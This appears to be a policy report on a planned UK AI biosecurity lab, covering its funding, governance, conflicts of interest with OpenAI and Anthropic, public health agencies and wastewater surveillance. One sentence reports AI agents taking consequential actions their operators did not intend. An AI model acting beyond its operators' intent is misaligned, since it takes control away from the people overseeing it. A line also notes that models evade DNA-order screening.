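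That restriction could be a problem for the lab, which is supposed to deploy tools as well as do research. Giving the UK Health Security Agency an outbreak-warning system built on GPT-Rosalind, for example, might go beyond internal research. OpenAI's *Rosalind* is somewhat reassuring because it recommends programmatic access to the model for building research applications and internal tools, subject to a review of the organisation. The lab may also have negotiated its own terms.

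The programme's policy on openness could cause more friction. OpenAI expects projects to distribute their results for the greatest public benefit and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for this. That suits a project such as a better way of modelling influenza. But the lab will work with defence scientists, and the government would not want to share a study of which organisms British surveillance would miss.

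OpenAI lists "monitoring and enforcement" among its safeguards for biology, and the approved organisation must also watch for misuse by its own people once they have access. OpenAI's form also requires organisations to remove access promptly when it should end, so the lab would have to close the account of a scientist who left, for instance. It is much less clear on what terms OpenAI could cut off the whole lab, how much notice it would give, and whether a British minister could do anything about it. The Cabinet Office did not address these questions.

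If OpenAI applies its usual criteria, the lab must name a person responsible for safety and show that its controls against insider threats work before it can use the best models. It cannot yet do either, because it is new and has no announced director. Appointing this person and setting up the controls will take time, although the lab would need both anyway to guard against account misuse.

The announcement gave less detail about Anthropic's side, promising "trusted model access" without naming a programme or any conditions. Since Anthropic also restricts biological questions that people could misuse, the lab will presumably need a similar process, with checks on the organisation and looser limits for approved users. Anthropic's technical support could be more useful than its credits in the first year, because a new lab will have many problems to solve at once and a few engineers who know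 the models well could save it months.

### Does the lab depend too much on American companies?

The HM Treasury release also promised to cut the UK's dependence on other countries. That promise, like Narayan's warning against relying entirely on overseas technology, is hard to reconcile with the lab's American backers. Stan reported that the American chip company Nvidia had pledged $250 million of computing (about £187 million at the same exchange rate) to UK research on AI safety earlier in October. Like the companies' support for the lab, Nvidia's pledge was not in cash.

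Dependence on OpenAI's models could disrupt the lab's work. In the autumn, seven weeks after OpenAI began charging for GPT-Rosalind, the models it had started with were gone from the price list. A lab that had spent those weeks testing an old model for outbreak detection might have had to start again with its replacement, because a new model can be better on average and still fail at something its predecessor did well. OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data, to new users, so the lab would need a special arrangement to use it to train a model on British surveillance data.

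A bigger problem could come when the credits run out. If the companies' support lasted five years at an even rate, the lab would be using up to £40 million of AI a year alongside £20 million of public money. Continuing at the same level and prices would then take up to twice its public budget for models alone. Cutting back could be difficult, because free use encourages people to build systems that rely on heavy use. The companies might also gain some influence over what the lab chooses to do.

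Still, the case for accepting the support is strong. The lab's purpose is to apply frontier AI to biosecurity, and no British-owned company makes general-purpose models as capable as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Waiting for a domestic alternative might take years, and outbreaks would still occur in the meantime. If the lab instead paid for American models out of its £100 million, it would be just as dependent on American companies and have less money for scientists.

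Narayan warned against relying *entirely* on foreign technology, which the lab would not quite do, because Basecamp is British. Having two large suppliers, and possibly DeepMind as a third, also gives the lab some protection if one raises its prices or withdraws. This protection depends on the lab designing its software so that it can change models without starting again, and keeping its own data and tests for judging a replacement. A busy new organisation may be tempted to put off this work.

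Of the lab's two initial tasks, surveillance is more vulnerable to a loss of model access than vaccine design. If a company withdrew its model after it had helped design a vaccine, the lab would still have the design. But a surveillance system has to work every day, and a sudden loss of access would do the most harm during an emergency. It would therefore make sense for the lab to use the American frontier models freely for research, but to build its daily surveillance around models it can run on computers under British control, even if they are somewhat less capable.

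## Who will run the lab, and how independent will it be?

By early December 2026 the government had not publicly named anyone to run the lab. The Cabinet Office has promised an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but in October it did not say who would appoint the board or which minister would answer for the lab in Parliament. "Independent non-profit" could mean a charity that ministers influence only through its funding, or a company whose whole board they can replace.

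### The launch so far

The advisory committee will draw on academia, industry, charities and other voluntary organisations. The Cabinet Office promised details "in due course". In October, it named no members and did not say whether employees of the lab's corporate backers could join.

A committee of this kind has much less power than a board, which normally appoints the director, approves the budget and has legal duties. A director is free to ignore a committee's advice. The Cabinet Office did not mention a board, or the legal form that would determine who would appoint one. That was a bigger gap than the missing director, site and start date, which drew attention on the day.

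In the six weeks after 24 October, the press reported no appointment, site or opening date for the lab, and no ministerial answer to Parliament about it. Work may have continued unreported, with officials recruiting or drafting legal documents. The lab could register as a company within a day, and Companies House, the public register of companies, would then list its directors and publish its rules. If the lab became a charity, the Charity Commission's register would list its trustees. Either entry could appear before a press release.

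Parliament already has an inquiry that could take up the lab. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began a long-term inquiry into AI on 13 October, eleven days before the announcement. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said that AI companies must not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control". The committee first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials.

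This committee's lead role on the lab may depend on which department sponsors the lab, because a different committee normally scrutinises the Cabinet Office. Narayan is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), so his involvement doesn't show which department sponsors the lab.

### What "independent non-profit" can mean

UK law has no single form with this name. A common choice is a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. The company's articles of association usually let the members appoint and remove the directors, and can forbid the company to distribute profits. If the lab took this form, its independence would depend mostly on who its members were. A minister who was the only member could replace the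 board, but if the members were universities and foundations, the government would have to rely on its funding for influence.

Such a company can also register as a charity. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, is one example. The directors are then the charity's trustees and must act only to further its purposes. A minister may have the right to appoint some of them, but they cannot simply follow the minister's orders or put a corporate donor's interests above the charity's. Charitable status would also help attract the philanthropic money the government hopes for, because many foundations give only for charitable purposes.

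Alternatively, the lab could be an arm's-length body, a public organisation that works at some distance from ministers. Ministers usually appoint the chair and most of the board, set the budget and agree a framework document that defines what the body may do without permission. Some arm's-length bodies are also companies. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) classifies an organisation as public or private mainly by who controls it, whatever its founders call it. If ministers kept the power to appoint most of the lab's board, the ONS would probably classify the lab as public. The Treasury's controls on high salaries could then apply, which would make it harder for the lab to hire from AI companies, as it hopes to do.

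Ministers can attach conditions to a grant whichever of these forms the lab takes. Typically, the grant agreement sets out what the recipient may spend the money on, and the department pays in instalments, requires regular reports and can recover misspent money. The department's most senior official answers to Parliament for the spending. Conditions can be loose, leaving the lab to run a five-year programme as it sees fit, or so tight that officials approve each project. If ministers could withhold yearly instalments of the £100 million, they would have considerable power over the lab even if it were a charity with no government trustees.

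Freedom of information law, which lets anyone request information from public authorities, would cover a company whose only members were ministers or other public authorities. If even one member were private, such as a foundation, the law would not normally cover the company unless ministers specifically added it. Journalists could still ask the sponsoring department for its own documents about the lab, though the department might withhold many of them under the exemptions for national security and commercial secrets.

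The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, can examine how a department manages a grant and can see the recipient's relevant records. Its power to examine the whole organisation is narrower. One legal route to doing so covers bodies that have government-appointed members and receive more than half their income from public funds. If the lab's accounts recorded the companies' support, including model credits, as income at face value, the government would provide at most half of the total and the lab would not qualify. Ministers could avoid this problem by making full NAO access a condition of the grant.

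The table sets these forms beside AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science.

| | Who appoints the board | Ministers' main source of influence | Does freedom of information law apply? | Does the NAO audit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company limited by guarantee | Usually its members | Grant conditions, and votes if a minister is a member | Only if all members are public authorities, or ministers add it | It can follow the grant; a full audit needs a legal basis or an agreement |
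| Charity | Its members or existing trustees, sometimes with outside appointments | Grant conditions | As for a company | As for a company |
| Arm's-length public body | Usually ministers, at least for the chair | Appointments, budget and framework document | Usually | Usually |
| AISI | It has no legal board of its own | Direct instructions | Yes, through its department | Yes, through its department |
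| ARIA | Ministers appoint the chair and other non-executives | Appointments, funding and national security directions | No | Yes |

A charitable company limited by guarantee seems the most likely legal form for the lab. It fits the words "independent" and "non-profit", can accept money from foundations, and doesn't need an Act of Parliament. But the Cabinet Office has not ruled out other forms, and a company that ministers controlled could also call itself an independent non-profit.

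### How far AISI is a model

The Cabinet Office compared the lab with AISI in only two respects. Like AISI, the lab will recruit technical experts from industry and universities and have "sufficient autonomy to move with the speed and focus" of a company. This autonomy means freedom from slow procedures, but the Cabinet Office did not say whether the lab would be free to criticise ministers or publish findings they disliked. Stan wrote at the launch that the lab would be "run along the lines of" AISI, which goes further than the official text.

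Legally, the two would be quite different. In October, Narayan described AISI as "a brilliant part of the British state", with over a hundred technical experts. The government's biography of AISI's interim director, *Adam Beaumont*, also calls it a government organisation. Beaumont was previously chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI owes its freedom to the support of ministers, who can change its direction when they like. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and turned it more towards security, without needing a vote in Parliament.

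The comparison works better for staff and for relations with companies. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, argued that AISI won the companies' trust partly by hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to let AISI test models before release. In spring 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and The Star reported that AISI published its findings within six days of the model's announcement. The lab could hardly do its work without specialists the companies trust this much.

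That trust did not guarantee access for long. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, and that some people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models in future. Being part of the state therefore gave AISI no power to insist on access. The lab has a public promise of access from the same company, but nobody has published terms that would make it enforceable.

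Being part of the state does make it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. On 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons about AI agents that had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of these incidents, and AISI had reported one of its own. The lab may well run similar agents on sensitive biological data. Narayan is directly responsible for AISI's mistakes, but no minister would be directly responsible for the lab's if it were a private charity. A grant condition could still require the lab to report serious incidents to the government quickly.

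ARIA is more independent. Parliament created it through a 2022 Act that barred ministers from abolishing it for ten years and left it outside freedom of information law. Ministers choose its chair but not its research projects, though they can give it directions on national security. The government announced its plan for the agency in the March 2020 Budget, but ARIA did not formally begin work until January 2023. If ministers want the lab working in 2027, they probably can't wait for a similar Act. Without one, the lab would have weaker protection, because a later government could let its grant lapse without asking Parliament.

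### The companies' influence

OpenAI and Anthropic make models that may add to the biological risk, and the lab will rely on those models to reduce it. This conflict of interest is milder than it would be if the lab judged the models' safety, because neither company has an obvious reason to want a worse warning system for influenza.

The conflict could still affect many of the lab's decisions. Its scientists might use a backer's model because it is free, even when a competitor's would work better. A director might hesitate to publish evidence that a backer's model had helped someone do something dangerous, or to start work on preventing misuse of AI. While providing technical support, Anthropic's engineers could also learn which threats worry the government most, and that knowledge would be valuable to a company that sells to governments.

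Ministers had a recent case involving Anthropic to learn from. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had hired Matt Clifford, who had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Narayan from Chi Onwurah, then chair of the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work.

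Officials had already approved the arrangement. They learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter of 18 September from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). The safeguards barred Clifford from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and from using ARIA information to the company's advantage. Stan (2026) wrote in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that they "lasted five days". After the resignation, Onwurah said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

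In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) made the broader criticism that British start-ups would now have to compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion against American dominance. Clifford's new job covers Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, which would ordinarily include a deal like the one for the lab. The Cabinet Office did not say who negotiated that deal, so there is no published evidence that he was involved.

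Clifford agreed to stay at ARIA until 6 November, and McDonald added stricter rules for that period. ARIA had to report every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards, and it could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic. ARIA, which is also a publicly funded science body, was under this ban when the government announced the lab on 24 October with Anthropic as a founding backer. McDonald imposed the ban because Clifford held both jobs, rather than out of a general objection to Anthropic. Still, it shows how seriously officials took a conflict involving one person, and the lab will have a financial tie to the company for years.

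The usual remedy, leaving the room when a conflict arises, would also work less well at the lab, because nearly every important decision there involves AI. ARIA funds subjects from neurotechnology to climate science, so a chair could miss the discussions that affected Anthropic and still do much of the job. Onwurah had asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by leaving the room. McDonald gave no threshold in his letter, though he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process.

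Other safeguards would suit the lab better. Its rules could keep the companies' employees off the board and let it publish results without the companies' approval. It could also publish its agreements with them, removing only security details. Senior staff could be required to declare shares in AI companies, since people who have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic often own some. The Cabinet Office's announcement included none of these rules, but it was a short news story about an organisation with no staff, and there is still time to write them.

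There is also a reasonable case for close ties. Companies whose products may increase a risk arguably ought to help pay for defences against it, and a lab that kept its distance would have worse tools and fewer people who knew how to use them. CEPA's account of AISI suggests that recruits from industry can make a public body more capable while leaving it able to act as a check on their former employers. AISI has continued to find serious gaps in the companies' safeguards. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the state funds AISI, whereas the lab could receive two-thirds of its support from the companies it might need to criticise.

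### Oversight of the lab's own research

Biological research is "dual-use" when people could use the same results to protect or to harm. For example, a model that predicts how a virus may change could help scientists design vaccines, but it could also help someone who wants to cause harm choose which changes to make.

Existing British rules deal mostly with physical materials. The Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories and requires them to notify it of riskier work with genetically modified organisms. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must tell the Home Office, and the police can require them to improve security. Developing a biological weapon is a crime. If the lab works only on computers and leaves experiments to its partners, the rules for laboratories will hardly affect it. None of these rules requires an outside review before a research group trains a biological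 AI model or releases it to the public.

Research funders fill part of this gap. The Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, for example, expect applicants to consider how others might misuse their work. The lab's funding will probably come directly from a government department, which would have to write a similar requirement into the grant.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended that AISI monitor specialised biological AI tools by regularly reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. It also warned against unduly hindering innovation, since scientists use most of these tools for good purposes. AISI could review the lab's tools in the same way. It would be well informed and more independent than the lab's own staff, but ministers who had promoted the lab would oversee both AISI and the lab.

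A good review would begin before a project does, because a dangerous result is hard to suppress once a team has it. The lab could sort projects by risk, approving a project to forecast influenza from hospital admissions within a day but sending a model of altered pathogens to a full panel. The panel would need members from outside the project, including security specialists, and the power to stop the work. A second check would come before publication, when the lab could choose, for example, to release a tool only to vetted users or publish a method without the data. The lab could also restrict its most sensitive data to a few named people and record each use.

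These reviews take time, and the Cabinet Office wants the lab to move as fast as a company. The conflict is probably manageable, because most work on early warning and vaccines would never reach the full panel. Careful review would also delay the lab far less than publishing something dangerous in its first year would.

The Cabinet Office has not said who will review the lab's projects and stop any that are too risky. The only candidate it has mentioned is the scientific advisory committee, which could not stop a project if its role is only to advise. The committee's members may also come from the same small field as the people whose work they would be judging. For now, the only published rules against misuse that are likely to apply to the lab are OpenAI's conditions for access. These cover only OpenAI's models, so they wouldn't apply to a risky project that used Basecamp's model. It would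 also be odd for an American supplier to police a British security laboratory.

Secrecy will make outside scrutiny harder, because the lab can say least about its riskiest projects. It could still publish each year how many projects its reviewers examined, changed or stopped, without describing any of them.

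## How will the lab work with the UK's existing biosecurity bodies?

The lab will depend on existing public bodies for things that no AI company can supply, such as patient samples, secure laboratories and the legal power to act on a warning. The Cabinet Office placed UKHSA, APHA and Dstl in the National AI Biosecurity Initiative alongside the lab, while the medicines regulator, the MHRA, will work with the lab separately. The Cabinet Office did not say who will do what, but judging by these bodies' existing duties, the lab will most likely build tools, and the agencies will decide whether to use them and how to act on the results.

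### What the four bodies do

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) deals with infectious diseases as well as chemicals, radiation and other hazards. In an outbreak, its regional teams trace people whom a patient may have infected, and its specialist laboratories identify organisms that hospitals cannot. It is an executive agency, a part of government with its own management, and answers to the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). According to its *UKHSA Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), most of its work covers only England, because the devolved governments run most health protection elsewhere. A warning system that the lab built with UKHSA alone could therefore miss an outbreak that began in Glasgow.

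A minister sets UKHSA's priorities each year by letter. The Department of Health and Social Care published the latest letter in *UKHSA priorities in 2026 to 2027* (2026) on 24 September, almost six months into the financial year it covers and a month before the government announced the lab. The lab can ask UKHSA for staff time, but only ministers can tell the agency to prioritise the lab's projects.

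APHA, part of the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), does similar work for animals and plants. It investigates outbreaks such as avian influenza and foot-and-mouth disease, and its main laboratories are at Weybridge in Surrey. The AI Biosecurity Lab needs APHA's data because many new human diseases come from animals.

Dstl, at Porton Down in Wiltshire, studies how to protect people from chemical and biological weapons. It also leads the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a network of laboratories that try to find out where an organism came from and whether someone grew or altered it in a laboratory. The MHRA decides which clinical trials may go ahead and which medicines may go on sale.

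In July 2026, the UK government reported that UKHSA already has AI tools that examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and predict which strains of avian influenza might jump from birds to people. The lab's first projects may well improve on tools like these.

### Where the lab fits in the 2023 strategy

The government set 15 outcomes under the four headings of the Biological Security Strategy (understand, prevent, detect and respond) and gave each one a lead body. The table lists the outcomes closest to the lab's work and some well outside it.

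| Outcome | Lead body in July 2026 | Do the lab's first tasks serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand: a real-time Biothreats Radar | Cabinet Office | Indirectly, through better warnings |
| Prevent: responsible innovation, including DNA screening | Science department (DSIT) | No |
| Prevent: keeping others from acquiring biological weapons | Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre | No |
| Detect: a national biosurveillance network | UKHSA | Yes |
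| Detect: rapid roll-out of diagnostic tests | UKHSA | Probably |
| Detect: microbial forensics | Ministry of Defence | Possibly |
| Respond: new treatments and vaccines within 100 days | DHSC and UKHSA | Yes |
| Respond: cleaning up a contaminated site | Defra | No |

Both of the lab's first tasks fall under outcomes that UKHSA leads or shares. If a new warning system failed, ministers would presumably question UKHSA first, even if the lab had written the software. UKHSA therefore has good reason to test the lab's tools thoroughly, and perhaps to adopt them slowly.

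The lab must leave much of prevention to others, including the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Under voluntary British guidance, suppliers should check their customers and the sequences they order. The UK government has surveyed how widely suppliers follow the guidance and planned to decide by July 2027 whether to make it legally binding. It was also considering laws on the misuse of AI in biology. The lab could write better screening software, which would be valuable because recent models have done well at evading current software, but it could not make any supplier use it.

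In its July report, the government judged that it had made progress on all 15 outcomes and would meet its medium-term commitments by 2028. Its best evidence of progress is probably the Biothreats Radar, which 14 departments and agencies now use and which helped officials during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. The government also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and planned to publish the lessons in winter 2026. The lab could use those lessons to find where the present system is slow.

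Progress in hospitals has been slower. The government had planned to extend a genetic testing programme for severe chest infections from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30. By July, 18 sites were running or setting up the service.

The government was assessing its own work, but outside opinion is fairly favourable. Mauroni, an American specialist in defence against biological weapons, called the strategy "well-developed and well-executed" in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*. The Tony Blair Institute had earlier called it world-leading, but thought that the UK had not yet built a response to match the threat. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* said that the real test was whether investment would match the ambition.

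### The £65 million outside the lab

HM Treasury said the £65 million was for surveillance and countermeasures, but didn't name a recipient or say how the money would be split between the two. Koopman, reporting on the Budget four days later, confirmed the £165 million total but described only the lab's share. UKHSA is the most likely main recipient of the £65 million because it leads in both areas. Some could go to APHA and Dstl, or to universities and companies through research grants.

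The phrase "priority pathogens" is also ambiguous. The UK Health Security Agency's *Priority pathogen families research and development tool* (2026) sets priorities by family for research on tests, treatments and vaccines. This makes sense because the next threat may be an unfamiliar relative of a known virus. But the government also used "priority pathogens" for the 12 organisms that UKHSA looked for in a wastewater project. The money would cover a short list of organisms much more thoroughly than whole families.

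The Department of Health and Social Care's *£33.2m to protect public from future epidemics and pandemics* (2026), from 8 October, describes earlier funding for eight vaccine projects, at an average of just over £4 million each. At that average, the £65 million would pay for about 15 projects, with almost nothing left for surveillance. That would be a useful amount of early research, but taking even one vaccine through large trials can cost more than the whole sum.

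It is also unclear how much of the £165 million is new money. By July the UK government had announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, including the use of AI in biosecurity. The Treasury called the October initiative new, but some of its funding may come from the £115 million.

### The division of work with AISI

AISI will presumably keep testing models while the lab builds defences. The government counts AISI's reports on biological capabilities as part of prevention, which is not among the lab's first tasks. The Cabinet Office did not describe any joint work between AISI and the lab.

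AISI could tell the lab which kinds of misuse are becoming easier, so the lab knows which threats to prepare for. The lab's scientists will work every day with models that have fewer restrictions, and could tell AISI about any dangerous ability they may notice that a formal test missed. Some of their work will overlap, because both need to measure how good a model is at biology, and they will compete for the same small group of specialists.

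A sensible rule would be for AISI to keep the job of judging whether a model is safe, and for the lab to report anything worrying to AISI. The lab would then not have to judge its own backers' products.

### An unusual result in a hospital sample

Suppose a patient arrives at an English hospital with severe pneumonia and the usual tests find nothing. The hospital then uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so no one has to choose in advance which organism to look for. In the NHS programme, this has taken seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The results show fragments of a virus that resembles one found in animals but isn't a close match for any on record.

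The lab has no part in the hospital's first decisions or in reporting the case. Doctors treat the patient and isolate them if the illness might spread. English law requires doctors to report certain named diseases, and any other infection that could seriously harm people's health, to an officer of the local council, who informs UKHSA.

UKHSA also has to recognise that the sequence is unusual, and the lab could probably contribute most at this step. By July 2026, eight large hospital sites were sending data to UKHSA's national platform, mSCAPE. The lab's software could search earlier samples from other hospitals for the same fragments, which staff there may have dismissed, and estimate whether they were just contamination.

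To do this, the lab would need patient data that it has no automatic right to see. The government's policy is to "share data by default", but it wrote that policy mainly for its own departments and agencies, and the lab will be independent. The universities of Birmingham and Edinburgh belong to the mSCAPE consortium, which sets a precedent for letting outsiders in. It would be simpler for UKHSA to run the lab's software on its own computers, so that the data never left the agency.

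UKHSA would want a second sample to confirm that a suspicious sequence came from a new disease. Its staff could examine the sample in a high-containment laboratory, which is designed to handle dangerous organisms safely. APHA could check whether vets had seen a similar virus in animals. If the sequence looked artificial, Dstl's forensic network could examine it, and the police would investigate a suspected attack. The AI lab could suggest which tests to run first or point out an unusual stretch of the sequence. The Cabinet Office has not described a high-containment laboratory within the AI lab, so the AI lab would have to rely on the agencies for this work.

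UKHSA would then judge the risk to the public. It can trace contacts, warn hospitals and advise ministers, and other departments can follow the incident on the Biothreats Radar. A magistrate can order someone to isolate if the council asks, and ministers decide on wider restrictions. The lab could forecast how the virus might spread under each option and start looking for treatments, but it could not order a test, isolate anyone or issue an official warning.

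The lab's software might give a strong warning that UKHSA thinks is a false alarm. An independent lab might feel obliged to publish the warning, which could cause needless panic, or it might stay silent about a real threat. Before the first emergency, the two bodies should agree how quickly UKHSA must answer a warning and who will speak to the public.

### Can the agencies use what the lab builds?

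Each warning takes up expert time. UKHSA's platform received about 900 samples from eight sites between October 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, 30 sites would send about 3,400 over a winter. Software that wrongly flagged 1% would produce 34 false alarms, or more than one a week. UKHSA could probably cope with that, but at 10% it would have to check almost two false alarms a day, and hospitals are only one source of data.

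The agencies' buildings are an older problem. In early 2024 the National Audit Office (NAO) reported that the expected cost of UKHSA's planned campus at Harlow in Essex had risen from £530 million to £3.2 billion, and its completion date had slipped from 2021 to 2036. In June 2025 the NAO warned that Defra and APHA would struggle with a severe outbreak of animal disease, citing a shortage of vets.

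The government has responded mostly by funding buildings. Later that June it announced £1 billion for Weybridge, which is to become the country's leading centre for animal biosecurity, according to Entrepreneur UK's *UK Invests £1bn in New National Biosecurity Centre* (2025). It has since added £580 million for Porton Down, partly for a new biological defence laboratory that *Project Andromeda* (Cazalet, 2026) described as secretive. Another £250 million is probably for Harlow, although the government's July report gives the site as Harwell, where Moderna has its vaccine centre.

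Most of this will come too late for the lab's first tools. As of July, the UK government had appointed a main contractor for Weybridge but had not begun main construction, and the business case for Harlow was still awaiting final approval. Old buildings hinder handling viruses more than running software, so the delays may slow the confirmation of a threat more than its discovery.

Staffing could be harder to fix. The government's plans for the coming year included recruiting and keeping people with the right skills, and the lab may make that more difficult. UKHSA needs people who understand both outbreaks and AI to judge whether a new tool works. The lab will want to hire the same people, perhaps at higher pay. It would help if the lab and UKHSA lent each other staff, since UKHSA's scientists could then shape a tool while the lab was still building it.

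The government also admitted that it had "too often" been risk-averse about using new technology. One remedy it proposed is a scale called deployment readiness levels. Officials in a food and environmental surveillance programme developed the scale to rate how ready a tool is for daily work, as well as how mature the technology is. A tool that did well in the lab's own tests could still get a low rating if, for example, nobody at UKHSA was responsible for answering its alerts at weekends.

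## How could AI help detect biological threats earlier?

AI could sort genetic data much faster than people can and recognise distant relatives of known viruses that ordinary software misses. It can do less about the more basic problem that an early outbreak leaves very little trace in most samples. The Cabinet Office made earlier detection one of the lab's first two aims but did not say how the lab would pursue it, and no technical programme seems to have followed. Existing systems are the best guide to what the work would involve.

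OpenAI, one of the lab's backers, published a rough list of possible uses in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The list includes metagenomic sequencing, searching many kinds of data for anomalies, sorting suspicious sequences, and combining clinical, genetic, farming and environmental information with public reports. OpenAI wrote this plan for its own partnerships four months before the UK's announcement, so the lab need not follow it.

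### From a sample to an alert

What a system can find depends on the samples it tests. A swab from a sick patient usually contains plenty of the organism that made them ill, but patients often reach hospital a week or more after infection. Sewage covers everyone connected to the sewer, including people who feel well, but it dilutes what they shed. Samples from livestock and wild birds can reveal a threat before it reaches people, and air samplers can cover a hospital ward or an airport hall. In Boston, SecureBio sequences pooled nasal swabs from the public and had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026.

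Laboratory staff then extract the genetic material and test it. Most routine monitoring uses PCR, the method used in laboratory tests for COVID-19, which looks for short sequences chosen in advance. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares this to searching a document for a particular word. PCR is quick and cheap, but it finds only the organisms it was set up to detect. Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require choosing targets in advance, so it can in principle detect a virus that nobody has seen before. Once sequencing has revealed a new threat, PCR is the fastest way to look for it in thousands of other samples.

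A sequencing machine produces "reads", short fragments of genetic code, which software compares with a database of known organisms. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025), in *METAGENE-1*, did this with American sewage, where most reads were 100 to 300 letters long, and found that 55% matched bacteria, 2% viruses and 41% nothing. Unknown sequences are so common that a system that raised an alarm for each one would be useless. Even the viruses in sewage are mostly harmless to people, since the great majority infect bacteria, according to *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity*.

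The software has to flag a much smaller group of reads. It might look for a sequence that resembles a human virus but differs from every known strain, or one that becomes more common each week. Specialists check what it flags, ask for further tests if necessary, and decide whether to alert the health agency.

### How many people are infected before an alarm?

For sewage, the answer depends mainly on how many reads the laboratory can afford and how much of the virus reaches the sample. The relation is:

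expected pathogen reads = total reads × B × infected fraction of the population

B is the pathogen's share of all reads, divided by the fraction of people infected. If B were 0.00001 and 1% of people were infected, one read in 10 million would come from the pathogen.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this relation in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by comparing sewage data with local infection rates. Using three of their datasets, they estimated that in a week when 1% of people caught the COVID-19 virus, it would account for between 0.38 and 240 of every billion reads, depending on the dataset. Differences between sewers, such as the amount of stormwater, probably explain some of this range, and laboratory methods explain some of the rest.

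Suppose a city of 1 million people sequences 1 billion reads of sewage a week and raises an alarm after detecting 100 reads from a new virus. At the best of the three rates, it would detect 240 reads by the time 1% of people had been infected, so the alarm would sound once 0.42%, or 4,200 people, had been infected. The table gives total infections before the alarm at each of the three rates, ignoring the time needed to process samples.

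| Virus reads per billion at 1% weekly infection | Infections before the alarm, at 1 billion reads a week | Infections before the alarm, at 10 billion reads a week |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 4,200 | 420 |
| 63 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.38 | No alarm, even if everyone caught it once | 260,000 |

More sequencing detects outbreaks earlier, but it is expensive. Grimm and colleagues estimated that detecting a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 after 0.01% of people had caught it (100 people in this city) would cost $1.98 million, $7.87 million or more than $1 billion a year at a single site, depending on the dataset. Ten sites at the lowest estimate would cost about £15 million a year, which is three-quarters of the lab's yearly public money if the £100 million has to last five years.

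Detection also depends on the type of virus. Norovirus, a stomach bug that people shed in large amounts, would cost only about $140,000 a year to detect equally early in the two better datasets. Influenza, which has caused several pandemics, did not appear at all in the ordinary sequencing data. A national system that relied on sewage alone could easily be slow to detect a new flu.

Laboratories can improve their chances of detecting a virus with enrichment, which uses chemical probes to pull chosen viruses out of a sample before sequencing. Enrichment reduced the yearly cost of detecting the COVID-19 virus from $7.87 million to $287,000 in one dataset and from $1.98 million to $69,100 in another. A British study, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses from wastewater* (Child et al., 2023), found that ordinary sequencing could not detect viruses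 well enough to track their variants, but enrichment provided useful detail on several respiratory viruses at once. However, the probes may make it harder to find viruses they were not designed for, and finding those viruses is the main reason to sequence everything.

Better samples would also help. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, noted that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the viruses than on who is sampled. In early results, human viruses made up a much larger share of aircraft toilet waste than of city sewage. A cleaner sample raises B for every virus, known or unknown, without AI.

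Real systems can do much better than the figures in the table when they are looking for a known virus. SecureBio (2026) reported that its American sewage network had picked up measles from what proved to be a single case among more than a million people, and had detected the virus 21 times by March. SecureBio said it did not know how many cases the network had missed. Measles is also easier to detect than a new threat, because a handful of reads that closely match a known virus is good evidence, whereas an unfamiliar sequence takes more reads to piece together and interpret.

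### Where AI enters

AI could help classify genetic sequences that have no close match among known ones. Standard software such as BLAST compares a new sequence letter by letter with known sequences, which works badly when the nearest known relative is distant. AI models trained on genetic sequences can learn broader patterns that a whole family of viruses shares.

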